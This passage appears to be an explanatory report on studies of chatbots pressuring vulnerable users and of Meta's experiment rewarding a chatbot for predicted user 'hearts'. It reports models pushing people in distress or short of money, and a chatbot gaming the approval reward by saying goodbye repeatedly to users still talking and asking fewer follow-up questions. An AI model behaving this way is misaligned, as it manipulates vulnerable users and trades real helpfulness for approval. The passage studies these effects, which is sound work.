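*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) measured how often 15 released chatbots push vulnerable users, such as people in distress or short of money, and found large differences between models. Across five conditions, GPT-6.1-sol did so in 1.4% to 2.1% of cases, GPT-4.1-mini in 12% to 80%, and Gemini-3.6-Flash in 8% to 89%. The low rates show that a capable model need not behave this way. Because the test measured behavior and not its causes, the high rates don't show that training on user feedback is to blame.

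The best evidence from real users comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies users would give a heart. They combined its predictions with helpfulness and safety scores to reward a 70-billion-parameter chatbot, and compared three versions on at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
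|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to people who were still talking. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The 28% gain in hearts was an increase from roughly 10 to 13 per 10,000 messages. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may be emotionally invested.

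Meta's experiment confirms that a chatbot trained on real approval learns tricks that its designers did not want, but it doesn't show that the chatbot changed what anyone wanted or believed. The reward scored one reply at a time, and ending conversations early seems unlikely to build dependence. Han and colleagues suggest exploring other signals next, including retention and trust, which would reward effects that last beyond a single reply. They warn, however, that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model.
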